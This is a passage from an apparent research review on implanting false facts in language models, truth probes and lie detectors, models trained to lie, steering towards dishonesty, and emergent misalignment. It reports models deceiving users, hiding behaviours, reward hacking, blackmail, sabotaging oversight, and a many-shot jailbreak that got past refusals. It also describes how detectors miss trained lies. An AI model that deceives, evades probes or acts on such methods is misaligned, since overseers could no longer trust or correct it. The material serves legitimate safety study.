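Longer reasoning also made little difference. The group implanted six false facts in Qwen3-32B and had it write up to 1,200 tokens of reasoning before answering. In one case the model wrote that 350°F is common advice for cakes, compared it with the implanted figure of 450°F, and selected 450°F. The researchers suggest that current reasoning training does not reward models for questioning their firm beliefs. Wang and colleagues found that implanted beliefs also persisted when the questions were translated into other languages and after later fine-tuning on mathematics.

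Across three families of open models, with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters, belief in the false facts stayed level or rose with model size. These models are all much weaker than the best models of late 2026, so the trend may not continue.

Training implanted blatant falsehoods less firmly. The model that had learnt the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Wang and colleagues found the same inconsistency in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which used the cube law in calculations but chose the real law when shown descriptions of both and asked which was more likely to be true.

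### What the probes found

Slocum and colleagues also trained a probe on general knowledge to classify claims as true or false from the models' internal activity, then applied it to the implanted claims. Except for the most blatant falsehoods, the probe mostly classified the implanted claim as true and the original fact as false. However, it gave much the same result for prompted models, which abandoned their claims under pressure. This kind of probe can therefore classify a claim as true even when the model does not firmly believe it.

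In a stricter second test, the group implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, and included another 20 facts in the test that they had not trained it on. They trained probes to tell false statements from true ones using 59 of the 60 subjects, and tested each probe on the subject left out. They implanted true facts so that a probe could not succeed merely by recognising what the model had learnt from synthetic documents.

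The probes identified most of the implanted falsehoods, including the blatant ones. They missed all the implanted events dated after the cutoff and three of the five dated before it. For those facts, the researchers found no single direction in the model's internal activity that separated the falsehood from real knowledge. A more complex classifier might still find a difference.

A successful probe does not prove that the model disbelieves a claim, because the probe could be detecting traces left by the training text. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text did. One probe seemed to respond partly to how normal a statement was, so it may have been detecting the style of the documents.

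### The fact turns up in unrelated answers

Training on documents about one subject also makes a model more likely to bring that subject up. Slocum and colleagues taught a model a false history of Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, in which the drug had excellent trial results and unanimous approval. Asked what to consider when choosing a career in healthcare policy, the model cited Relyvrio as an example. When the training left out the web pages and the tag, models mentioned the implanted subject much more often than the original model did, even in answers to distantly related questions.

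Mixing in web pages reduced the problem by showing the model that most text is about other things, and the tag reduced it further. Training includes the tag as input but does not teach the model to produce it, so the model can learn that this kind of text follows the tag. The tag works rather like a backdoor trigger, except that it mainly controls when the model raises the subject. If a user asks about the subject, the model still gives the false answer without the tag.

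Even with both measures, the models mentioned the implanted subject somewhat more often than before. They could rarely name it when told they had been trained on something false and asked what it was. But they often revealed it when asked whether they held any surprising beliefs, probably because so many of the documents had presented the claim as surprising. Someone with access to the original model can also compare its internal activity with the trained model's. In models trained without the tag and the web pages, the difference pointed to the implanted subject even when they were processing unrelated text.

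### Skills and the sense of what is real

Wang and colleagues found that the scores of Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B changed little on tests that included MMLU, GSM8K and TruthfulQA. GPT-4o mini scored much worse. OpenAI's service only allowed training on a chatbot's replies, so they had to present each document as a reply to a meaningless message, and they think this caused the drop. Training on documents can also make a model less fluent. The documents lack the format of a conversation, and some models trained on them fail to end their answers and run on into random text.

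The same group also trained models on false instructions for four dangerous activities, including making methamphetamine and Molotov cocktails. The models still refused to help when asked plainly. When the researchers got past the refusals with a prompt containing 400 examples of compliance, the models almost always gave the false instructions. One recipe for a Molotov cocktail called for orange juice and baking soda. Training on false recipes for methamphetamine and the poison ricin did not lower scores on MMLU's college chemistry questions, although those questions may not cover anything the recipes changed.

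In November 2026, Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, reported a kind of damage that ordinary benchmarks miss. They trained 25 copies of Qwen3-8B, each on 10,000 documents about a different false fact. Accuracy on MMLU, GSM8K and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, stayed within noise of the original. They then asked the models whether various things were real or fictional and compared the probabilities of the two words:

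p(e) = P(real) / (P(real) + P(fictional)),

where e is the thing in question. Half the things were real. The others were either famous fictions, such as Hogwarts, or names the researchers had made up, such as a mineral called orrenite and the Ondari River. The table gives the average p(e) for each group. Its last column is the difference between the two averages, which would be 1 for a model that separated them perfectly.

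| Fictional things | Model | p(e), real things | p(e), fictional things | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous fictions | Original | 0.994 | 0.002 | 0.992 |
| Famous fictions | Trained on one false fact | 0.988 | 0.063 | 0.925 |
| Made-up names | Original | 0.946 | 0.008 | 0.938 |
| Made-up names | Trained on one false fact | 0.963 | 0.343 | 0.620 |

After training, the models were much more likely to treat nonexistent things as real, even though the made-up names had nothing to do with the facts they had learnt. They were no more likely to treat real things as made up. The trivia experiments did not measure this kind of leakage. A plausible explanation is that training on 10,000 confident documents about something untrue teaches a model that confident text about unfamiliar things is usually accurate.

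The test comes from Nutter and colleagues (2026), whom Sutradhar and Roger also cite for the finding that this training can degrade a model in ways unrelated to the implanted fact. The two groups agree that there are side effects, but the size of this one is less certain. The figures come from a small model choosing between two words without reasoning first, and a model that leans towards "real" there might still express doubt in a full answer. Sutradhar and Roger also don't mention training these models on web pages, so the fuller recipe, which includes them, might do less harm.

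### Beliefs that fail to guide later learning

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tested whether an implanted belief affects what a model learns next. They studied reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score on a task without doing what the task was meant to require. Models that learn to do this can become misaligned in other ways, but this mostly does not happen if they are told during training that the hacking is acceptable. Jose and Stastny asked whether documents could teach a model that hacking is acceptable before this training began.

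Researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws in their systems. After this training, the model expressed this view far more often than the original when answering direct questions, doing related tasks and debating. It also judged its own hacking more favourably. The researchers then gave it programming problems whose faulty tests it could pass only by cheating, and rewarded it for passing.

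The model trained on the documents became more misaligned than models that had never seen them. If the implanted belief had guided what it learnt, it should have stayed well behaved apart from the cheating. Its average score on ten measures of misconduct, including blackmail and framing a colleague, ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 over four training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 over five runs without the documents. Some of the difference was there before the model learnt to cheat, because the documents alone had made blackmail more common.

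Documents did steer later learning when they did not have to overcome an existing association. Jose and Stastny trained another model on documents that linked reward hacking to consequentialism, the view that the morality of an act depends on its results. After this model learnt to cheat, it gave consequentialist reasons more often. Learning to cheat without the documents had no such effect. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) likewise found that two models could learn different values from identical later training, depending on which documents they were trained on first.

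Jose and Stastny conclude that a model can appear to hold a belief while the older association still controls how it generalises. Their experiment shows that a model can pass tests of belief and still not act on that belief after more training. However, they tested only one model and one set of tasks, and whether cheating is acceptable is a question of values, so the experiment does not show that a model taught to bake at 450°F would go back to 350°F.

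### Mistaken more than lying

A model trained on documents that assert a plausible false fact is better described as mistaken than as lying, because it uses the falsehood in tasks that do not mention it and keeps to it when asked what it really thinks. Sutradhar and Roger found further evidence with a tool that translates a model's internal activity into the words it points towards. When they put a false fact in the original model's prompt, an average of 0.534 of the top ten words at each position meant something like "false" or "wrong", compared with 0.007 for true facts. A model trained on one false fact still registered other false facts as false, with an average of 0.324, but its average for the fact it had been trained on was only 0.006.

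Neither description fits the blatant cases well. The model with the false law of gravity uses it in calculations but can identify it as false. Wang and colleagues found something similar with the claim about code reviewers. When told to hide security flaws in its code, their model sometimes added the comment that was supposed to make reviewers look away. But when asked to compare the true and false accounts, it almost always recognised the claim as false.

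The method is also meant to make the model wrong about whatever follows from the false claim. A wrong answer outside the target subject counted as leakage in the trivia models, but here a wrong estimate of a bakery's maintenance costs is a sign of success. The drawback is that errors appear in every task that depends on the claim, so a cook who never asks about oven temperatures could still get a smart oven that burns cakes.

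Sutradhar and Roger tried to make such beliefs easier to switch on and off. They trained one model on documents about many false facts, with each document preceded by its fact in a marked part of the prompt. They then put new false facts in that part of the prompt. On simple questions, Qwen3-8B acted on the new fact without mentioning the prompt 9% of the time before training and 86% of the time after training on 10,000 facts. The trained model also kept more of its ability to recognise made-up names than models trained on a single fact did, but it abandoned the false fact more easily when users objected. A larger model, with 27 billion parameters, also usually acted on the fact, but it did so without mentioning the prompt at most 20% of the time. In most cases it was following the prompt, which is weaker evidence of belief.

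Documents can also teach a model what its own character believes, separately from what is true. *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* describes training Qwen3-32B on documents in which a claim is presented as false but Qwen3 believes it. The model then acted as if it believed the claim only when the system prompt identified it as Qwen3.

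## Does the model still represent the truth? Evidence from internal activity

A model that consistently gives the wrong length for a river may still represent the true length and convert it into a false one for every answer, or it may have come to represent the wrong length. Researchers might never be able to tell which by questioning the model alone, so they have looked for the difference in its internal activity.

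### How a truth probe works

To build a truth probe, researchers collect statements they know to be true or false, run each one through the model, and record the activity at one layer as a list of numbers, h. They then fit a list of weights, w, and a single number, b, so that the score

sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)),

is close to 1 for the true statements and close to 0 for the false ones. The product w·h multiplies each number in h by its weight and adds up the results. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activity, which researchers often call a truth direction.

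In Llama 3.3 70B, h has 8,192 numbers, but suppose it had only two, and the fitted probe had w = (2, −1) and b = −0.5. A statement that produces h = (1, 0.5) gives 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1, for a score of 0.73, so the probe rates it as probably true. A statement that produces h = (0.2, 0.9) gives 0.4 − 0.9 − 0.5 = −1, for a score of 0.27, so the probe rates it as probably false.

The usual measure of a probe is its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one. If three true statements score 0.9, 0.73 and 0.4, and three false ones score 0.6, 0.27 and 0.1, the true statement scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5, and a lower value means the probe tends to score false statements higher than true ones.

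Classifying a single answer as true or false also requires a cutoff. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of true statements that score above the cutoff and the share of false statements that score below it. In the example, a cutoff of 0.5 gives a balanced accuracy of 0.67. A cutoff of 0.95 would label every statement false and lower the balanced accuracy to 0.5, although the AUROC would still be 0.89.

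### From true sentences to deception

In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained small neural networks to label statements as true or false from a model's internal activity. The networks were right 71 to 83% of the time, according to an overview in *Can LLMs Lie?* (Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025). Burns and colleagues found a method that needs no labels, because it looks for a direction in the model's activity that gives logically consistent results for contrasting answers to the same question. Marks and Tegmark then showed that simple linear probes work well in large enough models and carry over between data sets.

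Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, recount that Levinstein and Herrmann's probes failed to transfer from plain statements to negated ones. Bürger and colleagues later explained such failures by finding two directions in models' internal activity, one that tracks truth in general and one that depends on whether the sentence is negated.

A lie detector needs to recognise when a model is being dishonest, which is a different task from recognising a false sentence. *Representation Engineering* (2023) describes a probe that identified with over 90% accuracy whether a model had been instructed to be honest or dishonest. The probe's readings also differed between honest and dishonest answers when the model had an incentive to lie but no instruction to.

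Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) extended this approach to strategic deception, such as a simulated trader hiding its use of inside information. They put the same factual sentences after prompts that called for honesty and prompts that called for deception, cut off the end of each sentence, and trained a probe on the model's activity at the last few remaining tokens. They reported AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999. With a cutoff that flagged 1% of ordinary replies, the probe detected at least 95% of deceptive ones. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated the work in *Did you lie?* and found a discrepancy in the code that set the cutoff. Correcting it reduced the share detected to 73.2%.

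Probes have also detected backdoored behaviour. In Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents*, researchers built a probe from simple pairs, such as "yes" and "no" answers to a question about whether the model was doing something dangerous. The probe worked across different triggers and training methods because the models' internal activity differed clearly depending on whether a prompt would set off the backdoor. A similar probe might detect when a topic-selective model is about to give a false answer, but it would not show whether the model still represents the right one.

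### General and local truth directions

Ying and colleagues assembled statements whose truth depends on one of five things: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction (such as who carried the One Ring to Mordor) or ethics. Probes trained on any one kind of statement separated true from false almost perfectly within that kind and also worked well on the other four.

They did not transfer to two kinds of lying. The first was sycophantic lying, in which a model changes its answer to agree with the user. The researchers asked Llama 3.3 70B science and mathematics questions from MMLU, then asked again as a user who claimed expertise and preferred a different answer. If the model switched, they counted the new answer as a lie. For the second kind, they told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person and counted its true statements as lies, because the user expected false ones. The AUROC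 was about 0.55 on both tests.

The pretence test gives some evidence about what the probes track. A probe that tracked literal truth would rank the statements backwards and score near 0, while one that tracked whether the model was meeting the user's expectations would score near 1. A result near 0.5 fits neither explanation.

Ying and colleagues trained a probe on all the kinds of statement together, and it could tell true from false in every kind. A general truth direction therefore exists, even though training on one kind of statement does not find it. After removing the general directions from the data, they found others that performed well on one kind and close to chance on the rest. They conclude that truth directions range from general ones to ones specific to a single kind of statement, with many shared by only some kinds.

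They could predict almost exactly how well a probe would transfer by comparing the weights of two probes, A and B:

similarity = w_AᵀΣw_B / (√(w_AᵀΣw_A) · √(w_BᵀΣw_B)).

Here Σ is the covariance of the test data, which records how much the activity varies in each direction. If w_A = (1, 3) and w_B = (1, −3), the cosine of the angle between them is −0.8, so the probes look almost opposite. But if the second number in h has only a hundredth of the variance of the first, the formula gives 0.83, because the probes differ only in their weight on the second number, which barely varies. The formula explained 98% of the variation in transfer, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

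Later training can also move these directions apart. Probes trained on the factual kinds scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the pretrained versions of two Llama models, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. Training a model to misstate one topic might likewise change how it represents those falsehoods, so that a probe built for ordinary facts no longer detects them.

Ying and colleagues' results suggest that probes generalize better across subjects than across the reasons a model says something false, though they did not test a model with a distorted topic. A probe trained on geography may well work on history in an honest model but fail on a model trained to misstate history.

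Training the probe on the target topic does not solve this. An auditor who knows the history can label the statements correctly, but the probe may learn to detect which statements the model has learnt to make instead of which are true. If the model always asserts the false version, both signals separate the statements equally well. A probe trained on many other subjects and many kinds of lying is a better choice, though Ying and colleagues warn that it may still miss new kinds.

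### The trace left by wrong answers

*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (Zolfaghari, 2026) studied models closer to the ones this report is about. Zolfaghari fine-tuned two copies of each of five open models, one on correct answers to TruthfulQA questions and the other on plausible wrong answers. A probe could tell the two copies' activity apart with an AUROC above 0.999. For four of the five models, it did nearly as well on MMLU questions, which were not used to train the probe.

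Two further tests weaken this result considerably. Zolfaghari fine-tuned another pair of copies on random data unrelated to honesty, and a probe could tell those apart almost perfectly too, so fine-tuning of any kind evidently leaves a strong trace. The direction of that trace was nearly unrelated to the one that separated right from wrong answers, so it probably does not explain the whole result. However, the original probe's AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59 when Zolfaghari reworded the questions, and a signal for dishonesty should not depend so heavily on wording.

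Zolfaghari's near-perfect probe identifies which copy of the model produced the activity. The experiment does not show that the models trained on wrong answers still represented the right ones, and Zolfaghari does not claim that it does. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found that their classifier became worse at telling wrong answers from the truth after similar training, which suggests that such training can weaken the truth signal itself.

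### Lie detectors on models built to lie

To test lie detectors, researchers train models, called model organisms, to be dishonest in known ways. Anthropic published a large test covering 32 such models in November 2025, according to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of November 2025*. The summary *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models* reports that simple methods worked best. General honesty training raised the rate of honest answers from 27% to 65%. When researchers separately asked the models whether their own answers were lies, the models' judgments had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.88. So at least some models trained to lie still had information that distinguished their lies from honest answers.

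The rise to 65% may overstate the gain in honesty. *Brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work* describes models that had learnt to follow a hidden instruction. After honesty training, they often stopped following it but still said they did. A test that checks only for a confession would count these false confessions as honest.

Asking models whether they lied does not always work as well. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 labelled answers from open models in 12 situations that encouraged lying. They fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 models to say whether they had lied. On the kinds of lie used in training, the AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95, but on new kinds it stayed between 0.70 and 0.75, little better than without fine-tuning. The much larger Qwen3-235B reached 0.98 to 0.99 with prompting alone.

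Hopkins and colleagues suggest that a model may have no access to the cause of its answer. In one test, the model picked a wrong option because a star marked it, then justified the choice using the question's content. If information about the star's influence doesn't reach the computation that produces the explanation, training cannot teach the model to report it. The labels may also be wrong, because an answer was a reflex or because the situation changed what the model believed. When another model reviewed the labels, about a quarter of them changed.

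Cooney and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, tried to build models whose beliefs they could check. They trained 13 model organisms from two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models. These models wrote out reasoning that revealed a hidden behaviour, then denied it in their answers. One reasoned that the user was female and chose French word endings to match, but told the user it had no information about their gender. The researchers also checked that the hidden beliefs affected tasks unlike those in training.

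The table compares the median results of three detectors on these models and on models that were only prompted to lie.

| Detector | What it reads | Balanced accuracy, prompted → trained | AUROC, prompted → trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe in the style of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues | Activity during the answer | 0.85 → 0.52 | 0.91 → 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | Activity when the model replies to that question | 0.81 → 0.65 | 0.87 → 0.75 |
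| Unrelated questions | Probabilities of "yes" and "no" on 50 follow-up questions | 0.85 → 0.50 | 0.93 → 0.62 |

The first probe still scored lies higher than honest answers fairly often, but its cutoff, set on ordinary chat replies, no longer separated them. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model would need known lies from that model to choose a better cutoff. For the "Did you lie?" probe, the fine-tuning itself seems to be the problem. The probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on models prompted to hide what they knew about the user's gender, so it could detect that behaviour before fine-tuning.

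A separate model that read the written reasoning did best, at 0.82, but the researchers had selected cases in which the reasoning revealed the belief, which favoured this method. Their selection reflects a circular problem, because researchers must show that a model believes something else before they can show that it is lying, and that is already a form of lie detection. The test therefore leaves out lies that no existing method can expose.

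Earlier model organisms give even weaker evidence. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families and found little sign that most of the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. According to a summary of *Did you lie?*, Llama 3.3 70B, the base model for many of them, falsely confessed to hidden goals and similar behaviour on 17 to 27% of questions before any training to misbehave.

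Some of the 13 models resemble topic-selective ones. One invents citations only on questions about AI safety, and another does badly on mathematics in English but performs normally in other languages. However, the test scored only what the models said about themselves, such as whether they invent citations, so detectors might do better or worse on false statements about the world, like a wrong date or the wrong length for a river. Casademunt and colleagues found probes useful on censored Qwen3 models, whose falsehoods are about the world.

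### Steering a model towards lying

Researchers can test whether a model uses a signal that a probe can read by changing the model's internal activity and checking whether its answers change. Huan and colleagues did this with Llama 3.1 8B, which they instructed to lie about simple facts. At the fixed tokens between the user's question and the reply, the middle layers already pointed towards false answers, such as Sydney for the capital of Australia. The model often told the truth when the researchers switched off parts of the earlier layers at those tokens, or when they switched off 12 of its 1,024 attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. The true answer was evidently still available while the model lied.

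For finer control, the group calculated the average difference in activity between prompts that asked for lies and prompts that asked for honesty. They then added a multiple of this difference, v, to the activity in six middle layers:

h′ = h + λv,

where a positive λ pushes towards honesty and a negative one towards lying. With a prompt that told it to lie, the model was honest 20% of the time. Setting λ to 1 raised this to 60%, and setting it to −1 lowered it to 0%. The group also measured accuracy on MMLU.

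| λ | Direction | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | Towards lying | 57.1% |
| 0 | None | 61.3% |
| 0.5 | Towards honesty | 59.4% |
| 1 | Towards honesty | 59.7% |

Pushing the model towards lying lowered its MMLU score by 4.2 percentage points, compared with less than two for pushing it towards honesty. The larger drop may not be a loss of skill, because a model more inclined to lie may also choose wrong answers to questions it could have got right. The group did not report MMLU scores at λ = −1, the setting at which honesty disappeared, so how the strongest push towards lying affects the score is unknown.

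This steering affected every subject. Someone could limit it to a chosen topic by adding v only when a detector flagged a question as being on that topic, which would leave other answers unchanged as long as the detector made no mistakes. Huan and colleagues did not try this, but they found separate directions for white lies, malicious lies and lies of omission, so a developer might also be able to choose the type of lie.

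Steering works less well with other directions. When Zolfaghari steered models along the direction that separated the two fine-tuned copies, the effects were small and inconsistent, and strong steering often made the models repeat the same words. Ying and colleagues found that most of their local truth directions slightly increased a model's preference for right answers over wrong ones, while the general direction slightly reduced it. A direction that detects falsehoods well in many subjects may therefore play little part in producing the model's answers.

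### Reflexes, style and what a reading can establish

Smith and colleagues object that a detector tested on simple falsehoods may not work on strategic ones, which are told because of what they will make the audience think. An observer can look for strategy by changing what the audience believes and checking whether the behaviour changes. For example, a dog that whines to go out when it only wants to play may have learnt that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining at an owner who has plainly stopped believing it, that suggests a habit. Similarly, a model that gives the same false date to a sceptical historian and a trusting child is probably following a trained reflex.

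The distinction matters for probes because a probe can generalise only if the model has some internal signal that recurs whenever it lies. Smith and colleagues expect simple reflexes to rely on separate mechanisms that share no such signal. In an extreme case, a program that looks up every reply in a huge table would have nothing inside it that distinguishes lies from honest answers. They also do not think a belief requires an explicit internal representation, so a probe that finds nothing does not show that the model lacks the belief.

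A probe can also learn to recognise words about deception rather than deception itself. This can happen if researchers label answers as lies only when the model admits lying in its written reasoning, and the probe may then miss lies that the model never spells out. Smith and colleagues suggest that a model trained to answer falsely after a trigger may come to treat the trigger as changing the correct answer. A probe would then find no conflict between the answer the model gives and the one it treats as correct.

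For the model that says a 2,000 km river is 1,000 km long, a truth probe trained on other subjects could give three results.

| Probe reading | What it suggests | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 km looks true and 1,000 km false | The model still represents the true length | The probe responds to how familiar or normal each statement is |
| 1,000 km looks true and 2,000 km false | The model has revised the fact | The probe responds to the answer the model has learnt to give |
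| No clear difference | Very little | The probe does not transfer, or training has blurred the fact |

The second reading is weak evidence of a firm belief, because Slocum and colleagues also got it from models given the false fact only in a prompt.

Researchers can easily check some of the other explanations by applying the probe to the original model, rewording the statements, and testing the probe on a copy fine-tuned in the same way on true facts. None of these checks shows that the model uses the information the probe detects. To test this, researchers can change the activity along the probe's direction and see whether the stated length changes. They can also compare the probe's results with the model's plans. If the probe marks 2,000 km as true and the model also plans a 20-day boat journey while telling users that the river is 1,000 km long, the model probably still represents the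 true length.

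## When narrow bad training spreads to everything else

Fine-tuning a model on bad answers about one subject can change how it behaves on all the others. In early 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, and it began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. They named the effect emergent misalignment, and *Nature* published a version of their work in January 2026. The effect makes it harder to train a model to be untruthful about only one topic, because users would soon notice if it also recommended crimes.

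### Insecure code and its control

The training set had 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. It was adapted from data for the sleeper agents experiment, according to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that after the training, the model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for eradicating humanity.

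The model's rate of misaligned answers depended heavily on the questions. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, reports a rate of 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected, but only 6% on 48 that they had registered in advance.

Betley and colleagues also trained a control model on nearly identical flawed code, but with requests that presented it as material for a security course. Most of the broad misalignment disappeared, so the code alone cannot explain the effect. The new requests changed the implied intent. The speaker argument predicts this result, because someone who slips a flaw into a stranger's program is probably malicious, but supplying one for a lesson is helpful.

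The control worked less well in a smaller model. When Nadaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on both versions of the data, 1.8 to 5.2% of answers were misaligned after the insecure version and 4.5 to 8.0% after the educational one. In the first step of training, the insecure version did push the model towards misaligned answers slightly harder, as expected, but the difference was only about 7% of the push that both versions shared.

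### Bad advice in other subjects

Training a model on bad advice is closer to making it untruthful on chosen topics than training it on insecure code is. Turner and colleagues fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous recommendations about extreme sports. According to Wang and colleagues, models with as few as 14 billion parameters could give misaligned answers 40% of the time while 99% of their answers stayed coherent, so misalignment did not depend on a loss of fluency.

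Wang and colleagues at OpenAI extended the result to eight subjects, including law, car maintenance, mathematics and science. For each subject, GPT-4o wrote 6,000 questions, each with a correct answer, an obviously wrong answer and a subtly wrong answer. Whichever subject was used, training GPT-4o on either kind of wrong answer made it broadly misaligned, while training it on the correct answers did not. When asked for ways to make money quickly, the model trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

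Training on subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than training on obviously wrong ones. The grading may partly explain this, because models trained on obvious errors more often gave absurd answers, which the grader counted as incoherent. Still, a propagandist would have little reason to expect that training a model on plausible falsehoods would affect its other behavior less than training it on obvious ones.

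A language model wrote the bad answers in all these data sets, and it might have passed on some hidden trait through them. Two results make this less likely to be the whole explanation. Wang and colleagues also trained a reasoning model, o3-mini, by reinforcement learning, using a grader that rewarded wrong answers. The model received only a score for each answer it wrote, and it still became misaligned. Zhang and colleagues used chemistry answers that people had written on a question-and-answer site. Training on the most downvoted answers caused broad misalignment, but so did training on the most upvoted ones, to a lesser degree. Some of the effect may therefore come from fine-tuning itself, which can weaken earlier safety training.

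### From bad advice to dishonesty

A model can give malicious advice without lying, so these results do not show that the model becomes less honest. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested honesty with MASK, which compares a model's answers under pressure with its neutral answers. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on correct or incorrect answers in one field, then tested it on unrelated situations. In one, a model that had information that a product was under investigation for harmful substances told a customer the product was healthy.

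When the prompt supplied the relevant facts, the honesty score was 34.3% after training on wrong mathematics and 56.9% after training on correct mathematics. It was 38.0% after training on wrong medical answers and 55.1% after training on correct ones. When the prompt called for disinformation, the score was 36.8% after training on flawed code and 71.2% after training on sound code, but training on wrong mathematics did not lower it.

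Forgotten facts cannot easily explain the lower scores, because they would change the neutral answers too. Greater obedience might explain some of the drop. Many MASK prompts give the model a role that calls for a falsehood, so a model that refused less often would score worse even if it were no more likely to lie without being asked.

The effect was smaller on a second benchmark, DeceptionBench, which checks whether a model's final answer contradicts its reasoning. The deception rate was 34.5% after training on severely wrong medical answers and 22.2% after training on correct ones. But the original model's rate was 26.9%, so more than a third of this gap came from the correct answers lowering the rate. Training on severely flawed code did not change the rate.

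Small amounts of bad data sometimes made models less honest. When Hu and colleagues added bad medical answers equal to 1% of an ordinary instruction-following data set, Qwen2.5-7B's honesty score on MASK fell by a quarter relative to the original model, and Llama 3.1 8B's fell by about 8%. On DeceptionBench, Qwen became more deceptive with 2% bad data, but Llama did so only with about 30%.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory repeated the mixing experiment on four larger models and reported the results in version 1.5 of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026). With 1% bad medical data, the dishonesty rate rose by about 30 percentage points in Qwen3-235B and 24 in ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B. These increases are relative to the unaltered models, so they include any effect of the ordinary data. Reducing the share of bad answers from 50% to 1% lowered dishonesty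 in all four models but left much of it in place.

Training on risky financial advice had a similar but milder effect on Llama 3.3 70B. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) found in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* that the model's MASK honesty score fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. When they steered its internal activity along an honesty direction extracted from the original model, the score rose to between 74.6% and 79.4%, depending on the method. The bad training had evidently left that direction usable. But the same methods also raised the original model's score, from 53.6% to between 75.5% and 81.2%, so the recovery does not mean that steering reversed the specific damage.

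Dishonesty can also increase without the more obvious signs of misalignment. Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real coding tasks. It scored 0% on their main test of misalignment, but it became more deceptive, made up more facts and sabotaged oversight more often.

### A character the model already had

To find out why narrow training spreads, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many features. They searched 2.1 million features for those that became more active after training on bad answers, then strengthened or weakened each candidate to see whether the model's behaviour changed.

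The "toxic persona" feature had the strongest effect. In ordinary text, it responds most to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models suppressed such answers. Several other influential features involved sarcasm, including mock advice to do something reckless. The reasoning models' output sometimes named such characters explicitly. For example, after reinforcement learning on insecure code, one model wrote that it had a "bad boy" persona.

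The proposed explanation, a version of the speaker argument, is that fine-tuning strengthens a malicious character the model learnt in pretraining, so the character's other habits appear too. But a malicious character is not necessarily untruthful. Strengthening the toxic persona led the model to recommend more illegal acts but not to make more factual errors, whereas strengthening a feature for satire could produce them.

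Nadaf tested the explanation by looking for the character before any bad training. He had Qwen2.5-14B process the same text twice, once with a prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with a prompt that described the speaker as cautious. Since the text was identical, the difference in the model's internal activity came from the description of the speaker. He did this in four domains and found that a few directions in that activity accounted for much of the difference in each. On a scale from 0 to 1, the directions from different domains overlapped by 0.51 on average, compared with 0.0008 for random directions.

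He then removed these directions during fine-tuning on bad advice. If the columns of V are perpendicular directions of length 1, removing them from the activity h gives

h′ = h − VVᵀh.

For example, if V is the single direction (0.6, 0.8) and h is (1, 2), then h has a component of 2.2 along V. Subtracting 2.2 times V from h leaves (−0.32, 0.24), which has no component along V.

| What Nadaf did to Qwen2.5-14B | Misaligned answers |
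|---|---|
| Fine-tuned it on bad advice | 27.7% |
| Removed the persona directions during the fine-tuning | 0.0% |
| Removed the same number of random directions instead | 27.5% |
| Added the persona directions to the original model, at the highest dose that kept answers coherent | 45.4% |

This is good evidence that the directions help to cause the spread in this model. But training without them did not produce a model that is untruthful only on chosen topics. The model also stopped giving bad advice in the subject it had been trained on, and its score for that behaviour fell from 0.902 to 0. Nadaf notes that both results come from the same alignment scale, so the second is not independent evidence. Removing the directions after training was much less effective than training without them, eliminating only 36% of the misalignment.

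### Why the narrow lesson is harder to learn

A model could in principle learn to give bad medical advice without behaving badly in other areas. Soligo and colleagues (2026) compared this narrow solution with the broad one, in which the bad behavior spreads, and found the broad one much easier to reach. According to Zhang and colleagues, the comparison relied on measures of efficiency and stability. Roughly, a solution is efficient if a small change to the weights fits the training examples well, and stable if it still fits them after the weights are disturbed slightly.

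The persona explanation suggests why the broad solution might do better. If the model already contains a reckless character, training only has to make it more prominent, whereas a narrow solution also requires the model to learn when to suppress it.

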